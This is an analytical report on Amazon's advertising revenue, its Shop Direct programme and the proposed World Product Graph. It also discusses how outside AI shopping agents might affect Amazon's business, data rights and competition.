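Forecasts of spending through agents are much larger than anything measured so far. In 2025 Morgan Stanley predicted that agents would account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the total. It made the forecast before OpenAI gave up on Instant Checkout and before Muse existed, so it had little experience of such agents to draw on. Amazon could benefit from this growth if most of those agents turn out to be retailers' own assistants.

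### The advertising at stake

Amazon's advertising revenue was $19.64 billion in the third quarter, 11% more than a year earlier, according to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026). Growth was below analysts' forecasts and less than half the previous quarter's 26%. Advertising brought in $78.0 billion over the twelve months to September. Amazon (2026) had announced only that spring that the twelve-month total had passed $70 billion.

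Jassy said outside agents had not caused the slowdown. Amazon attributed it mainly to the timing of Prime Day, its annual sale, when brands advertise heavily. The sale had moved from July to June in most large countries, which shifted revenue from the third quarter to the second.

The second and third quarters together include one Prime Day in both years. Over those six months, Amazon earned $39.4 billion from advertising in 2026, about 18% more than the $33.4 billion it earned in 2025. The change in Prime Day's timing therefore explains most of the apparent drop in growth, but not all of it, because advertising had been growing at 22% in each of the four quarters before the sale moved.

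Amazon mentioned "a couple other timing factors" without naming them, and these may account for the rest. But it also forecast fourth-quarter growth in the high teens, close to the 18% and again below the earlier pace. Advertising growth seems to have slowed slightly, as it often does in large businesses.

Muse can't be the reason, because it could use Amazon's store for less than two weeks of the quarter and had far fewer users then than it did by late October. It is harder to rule out an effect from people who researched products in ChatGPT and then bought them elsewhere, since Amazon never sees those shoppers. But a loss large enough to slow a business of this size would probably have shown up as a surge in other retailers' sales through chatbots, and retailers had reported no such surge by the spring.

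Amazon could later lose advertising revenue, which was only 9.7% of its sales in the quarter but matters more to its profits than that share suggests. The North American and international segments, which contain the retail business, made a combined operating profit of $10.3 billion, and advertising revenue was almost twice that. Amazon doesn't publish the cost of running its advertising. If that cost is less than about half of advertising revenue, as seems likely, the two segments would have made a combined loss without advertising.

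Agents could affect only part of the $78 billion. The total includes commercials on Prime Video and advertisements that Amazon places on other companies' sites, which an agent's purchases do not affect. Agents can skip the paid listings in Amazon's own search results, but Amazon does not say how much of the total comes from them.

If outside agents placed 10% of Amazon's orders, the low end of Morgan Stanley's range, and ignored every advertisement, Amazon would lose about $7.8 billion a year in advertising revenue. This assumes that all of its advertising depends on shoppers looking at its pages and that each order brings in the same amount of advertising revenue. The loss would be smaller because video and outside advertising don't depend on those pages, and because brands might bid more to reach the remaining human shoppers. It could be larger if people used agents mainly for purchases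 that take a lot of comparing, since those shoppers see the most advertisements. Muse's average purchase of over $200 is weak evidence that they might.

Analysts took the risk seriously before there was any sign of damage. In 2025, EMARKETER's *Amazon’s Q3 results highlight AI’s growing influence across the organization* described Amazon's AI features as a way to keep shoppers in its own channels and make them less likely to use external agents. After Muse appeared, Justin Post of Bank of America described it as a test for Amazon, according to Constantin. JPMorgan analysts praised Muse as a powerful agent and thought tens of millions of businesses might eventually use it.

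### Whether Shop Direct keeps shoppers on Amazon

None of these figures measures the effect of Shop Direct. Its products appear in Alexa for Shopping, but the assistant's 400 million users include everyone who asked about something Amazon sells itself. Those people probably far outnumber the ones who asked about another store's products, so the assistant's growth would look much the same if no one had tapped a Shop Direct listing.

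In the results, Jassy said "broader selection" and faster delivery had helped Amazon gain market share in retail. He was more likely talking about goods on sale in Amazon's own store than about Shop Direct. Shop Direct broadens what shoppers can find, but when they follow a link and buy from a merchant, the sale counts towards the merchant's share. The programme could raise Amazon's share only if those shoppers came back and bought more from Amazon.

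Amazon's figures for the programme also do not show whether referred shoppers will start their next search at Amazon. The "millions" of referrals it reported in March count shoppers leaving for another store. That total would count a shopper who then bookmarks the boot maker's website and goes straight there next time, costing Amazon some of her future searches, the same as one who is pleased that Amazon found the boots and starts there again.

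Amazon could find out which is more common by hiding Shop Direct listings from a random group of customers for a few months and comparing how often that group and other customers come back to search. The limited test of 2025, when only some US customers saw the listings, would have been a good opportunity. Outsiders can't run this experiment because merchants see only the customers who reach their sites, and agent makers see only their own users.

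## November 2026: the proposed World Product Graph

On 13 November, just over two weeks after the news about the larger Shop Direct catalogue, Greg Bensinger of Reuters reported that Amazon had considered a much more ambitious project, a database called the World Product Graph. *Amazon’s plan to own the world’s product data* (2026) concerned an internal Amazon document about the database, which would hold data on virtually every product on sale anywhere, including products that Amazon doesn't stock.

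### A proposal, with some work apparently under way

The document is what Amazon calls a PR/FAQ, short for "press release and frequently asked questions". Employees write these documents, typically about six pages long, to argue for a new product or service. They write them as if Amazon were announcing the finished product, so this one has an aspirational release date of 1 October 2027. According to the Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post, some PR/FAQs never lead to a service, and people familiar with this project said Amazon might change or abandon it for financial or other reasons.

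Some work seems to have started. According to the document, Coca-Cola, Bayer and others had signed up to contribute product data. It also mentions a "CEO-level P&G/Amazon summit" about a trial with Procter & Gamble. None of the three companies responded to Reuters. One person told Reuters that, to get the project going, Amazon was moving staff in the division that manages its selection and catalogue.

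Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the plan. It said that "draft, outdated documents often paint an incomplete picture" and that a brainstorming document didn't necessarily reflect its current plans. Amazon treated the document as genuine but didn't say what had changed since its employees wrote it. The signed partners and staff moves suggest that the plan had gone beyond brainstorming. However, Coca-Cola and Bayer may have agreed only to ordinary data sharing, which Amazon's employees then counted towards the project.

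Ten days later, *Amazon's World Product Graph* (Ofonagoro, 2026) still described the graph as a proposal, and Amazon had announced nothing further by early December.

### How a product graph works

A product graph is a network with an entry for each product, part and store, joined by labelled links that record how they are related. An ordinary online catalogue has a page for each item, and much of the information on the page is text written for people.

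The table shows part of a graph for an invented vacuum cleaner, the Brisk 200.

| Entry | Link | Linked entry or value | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk 200 | replaces | Brisk 150 | The maker |
| Brisk 200 | weighs | 2.6 kg | The maker |
| Brisk 200 | takes | Type C dust bag | The maker |
| Brisk 150 | takes | Type C dust bag | The maker |
| Brisk 200 | on sale at | Amazon, $180 | Amazon |
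| Brisk 200 | on sale at | Hall's Electrical, $169 | Hall's website |
| Type C dust bag | on sale at | The maker's own shop, $12 | The maker's website |
| Brisk 200 | has a review | "Loses suction when half full" | A review site |

Suppose a shopper owns the older Brisk 150 and asks which bags fit it. The software starts at the Brisk 150, follows the "takes" link to the Type C bag, and then the bag's "on sale at" link to the maker's shop. If she asks whether the newer model is worth buying, the software can use the "replaces" link from the Brisk 200 to the Brisk 150 to compare the two. A search for the words "Brisk" and "bag" might find a bag for a different Brisk vacuum.

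The difficult part is deciding when two web pages describe the same product. Amazon might call the vacuum "BRISK Stick Vac 200-R" while Hall's calls it "Brisk 200 cordless, red". If the software also merges these with the Brisk 200 Pro, which takes a different bag, it will give wrong answers to owners of both models. Many answers may depend on one link in the graph, so a single wrong link can spread an error widely.

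### Where the data would come from

Amazon's employees wrote that some brands and retailers would send Amazon data continuously, and that Amazon would also crawl other retailers' websites. They said the project "depends on discovering how brands organize their products on their own websites". That makes sense for linking products like the vacuum and its bags, since a maker's website often lists accessories under the model they fit.

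The maker is the best source for most of the table, but it probably doesn't know Hall's current price. Amazon would have to get that from Hall's, either with its help or by reading its website.

All three companies that Reuters named are manufacturers, which have good reason to help. Bayer, for example, presumably wants shopping assistants to describe its medicines correctly. A store that competes with Amazon has much less reason to send its prices and stock levels. Amazon would therefore probably rely on crawling most for data from the companies least willing to share it. Reuters could not determine how Amazon planned to crawl these sites, or whether it would need permission in all cases.

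### The research that shoppers do elsewhere

The document's main commercial argument is that people leave Amazon to find out how products relate to one another, and have had to search brands' websites, review sites and technical forums for the answers. The owner of the Brisk 150 might go to the maker's website to check which bags fit and then buy them there. She might also see the new vacuum on the same page.

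The Jerusalem Post cites a 2025 report by the bank Morgan Stanley on where online shoppers begin.

| What the shopper is doing | Google | Amazon | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to research products | 57% | 16% | not given |
| Looking for a product they have already chosen | 23% | 41% | 18% |

Amazon is therefore strong once people have chosen a specific product, such as the Brisk 200, but Google is far ahead while they are still deciding whether to buy a Brisk. The first version of Shop Direct served people who already knew which brand they wanted, while the World Product Graph is aimed at people who are still deciding.

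These percentages differ from other figures because they measure different things. Someone who researched vacuums on Google and then searched for the Brisk 200 on Amazon would count towards both companies in Forrester's survey of where people had looked for products in the past month, but only towards Google in the first row of the table. Modern Retail's figure of 90% covers only people who already shop on Amazon.

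Morgan Stanley's report also came out well before Meta released Muse, so it can't show how many people now begin with an outside agent. It is better evidence of why Amazon would want to compete with Google. Reuters described the proposal as a response to Google, Walmart and AI agents.

### Errors and gaps in the assistant's answers

The document also acknowledged that Amazon's own AI shopping agent often gave inaccurate information. Slashdot, a technology discussion site, summarized the Reuters article in *Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data* (2026), which adds that some answers were incomplete.

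An incomplete answer can be harder to notice than a wrong one. If the assistant recommends the wrong dust bag, the shopper finds out when it doesn't fit, and Amazon may have to handle the return. But if it names only two of five suitable bags, either one will fit, and she has no reason to suspect that a cheaper one exists unless she looks elsewhere, which the assistant is supposed to make unnecessary.

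Amazon apparently disputed the criticism, telling Reuters that its assistant was already 97% accurate. The figure is third-hand, since InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Таємний план Amazon* (2026) took it from another website's account of the Reuters story.

Even if Amazon did give that figure, the document's claim could have been right, since the assistant may have improved after it was written. The figure would also depend on the questions Amazon tested. An assistant could do very well on prices and sizes, which are easy to look up, and still often be wrong about which parts fit which machine. It is also unclear whether Amazon would count an answer with three bags missing as accurate. And if each of the assistant's 400 million users asked one question, a 3% error rate would give 12 million of them a wrong answer.

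### Why better data could make the assistant cheaper

Better data would also let Amazon use cheaper AI models, according to Slashdot's summary. Amazon has explained that Rufus, the predecessor of Alexa for Shopping, used several models because some questions were much harder than others. A small, fast model could answer a question about a drill's wattage, while planning a camping trip took more reasoning and tools such as web search. Perloff reported in *Amazon Tries to Move Beyond AI Basics* that Rufus used a mix of Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's, and that Nova was reliable and cheap but could not fully replace its competitors.

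A graph could make some hard questions easy to answer. SGI Europe reports that Alexa for Shopping already takes product information from the internet as well as from Amazon. To find a bag for the Brisk 150, it may have to search the web, read several pages and judge which are reliable. With a graph, Amazon would do that work in advance, and a small model could look up the result.

Suppose researching the question on the web costs 5 cents and looking up the answer costs 0.2 cents. If 1,000 people ask, researching it separately for each person costs $50, while researching it once and looking up the answer 1,000 times costs $2.05. These prices are invented, but reusing the research saves money whenever many people ask about the same product.

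The savings disappear for products that nobody asks about. A database of nearly everything on sale would contain many such products, and Amazon would have to keep checking them because prices and stock change. Amazon could reduce the cost by updating obscure products less often than popular ones, but its answers about them would be worse. Slashdot's summary doesn't say whether Amazon's employees compared the savings with the cost of building and maintaining the database.

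### How the proposal differs from Shop Direct

Shop Direct is a set of listings that shoppers can already see and use. The World Product Graph would be a database used by Amazon's search and assistant, and it could include products that aren't listed anywhere on Amazon.

Shop Direct and the World Product Graph would also cover different products. Amazon sells the Brisk 200 vacuum, so Hall's offer for it does not belong in Shop Direct, even though Hall's charges $11 less. The dust bags do belong there, because only the maker sells them. The graph would include the vacuum, the bags and both stores' offers.

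The World Product Graph could improve Shop Direct by matching products across websites. Amazon could find products it lacks and add listings for them. It could also recognise that thirty shops are selling the same pyjamas and show them only once. When someone bought a Brisk 200 from Amazon, the assistant could mention that the maker sells the bags and link to them. If the matching worked well, it might also prevent listings like the sticker with a picture of trousers.

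Shop Direct could in turn supply the graph with current prices and stock levels, which merchants' feeds already contain. If the data licence Thompson described is broad enough, Amazon might not need to negotiate again to use the photographs and descriptions in those feeds.

The graph could also close Shop Direct's gap in price comparison, but only if Amazon chose to show shoppers competitors' lower prices, such as $169 for the vacuum. Ofonagoro expects a richer catalogue to help people compare models and check compatibility without leaving Amazon, but Amazon could offer both without showing those prices.

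According to Slashdot's summary, the graph is meant to keep both shoppers and AI agents from turning to Google or Reddit for product research. If that includes outside agents, Amazon would have to let them use the data, which would be a large change. InternetUA reports that Amazon blocked Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, in September along with Muse. Amazon could perhaps charge outside agents for access to the graph, which would fit Jassy's demand for a "fair exchange of value", but it has not announced any such plan.

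The proposal closely resembles Starfish, the 2025 project to make Amazon the best source of information on all products. Amazon has not said publicly whether one grew out of the other.

### Consent, data rights and competition

Merchants' complaints about Shop Direct also apply to the graph, and the complaint that Amazon copies catalogues without telling shops becomes more serious. In January, many shops learned of the copying only because Amazon's agent placed strange orders. If Amazon used a shop's data only to answer questions, there would be no orders and perhaps no listing, so the shop might never find out about the copying or know to disallow Amazon's crawler in its robots.txt file.

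Still, an answer about dust bags harms a shop less than an unwanted order does. The shop has no parcel to send and no refund to pay, and customers won't think it has joined Amazon. But unlike a search engine, the World Product Graph might not send the shop any visitors in return, since its purpose is to give shoppers fewer reasons to leave Amazon.

The graph could hurt review sites most. Copyright protects the wording of a review, but Amazon could try to avoid infringement by having AI summarise reviews in new words. Reviewers would still lose readers and the advertising income that paid for testing products. If enough reviewers gave up, the graph would have fewer good reviews to draw on.

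The competition argument is that Amazon would have data on other stores' prices and stock levels while running a store of its own. If it saw that Hall's had sold out of the Brisk 200, Amazon could raise its own price. Amazon has promised not to use data from Buy for Me transactions to make pricing or sourcing decisions, but that promise doesn't cover data from crawling.

A similar concern came up when Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered other retailers software for building shopping assistants. GeekWire's *Amazon offers its AI shopping tech to outside retailers* pointed out that these retailers would have to trust a company whose retail arm competes with them. AWS answered that they would keep control of their customer data, catalogues and business rules. That answer is reasonable for software a retailer runs for its own customers, but it would not work for the World Product Graph, where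 Amazon would hold the data and use it to serve Amazon's customers. In its statement to Reuters, Amazon offered retailers no comparable assurance.

The graph could also increase competition in product research, where Google has a large lead. A second company with good answers would give shoppers an alternative, and brands would depend less on their position in Google's results. Whether smaller stores benefited would depend on how often Amazon sent shoppers to them.

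A commenter on Slashdot argued that Amazon should fix its search before collecting more data, saying they avoided the site because they couldn't find things with it. A graph might help if the problem is that Amazon's software can't identify which products are alike or fit together, but it would do little if the problem is the number of paid listings at the top of the page.
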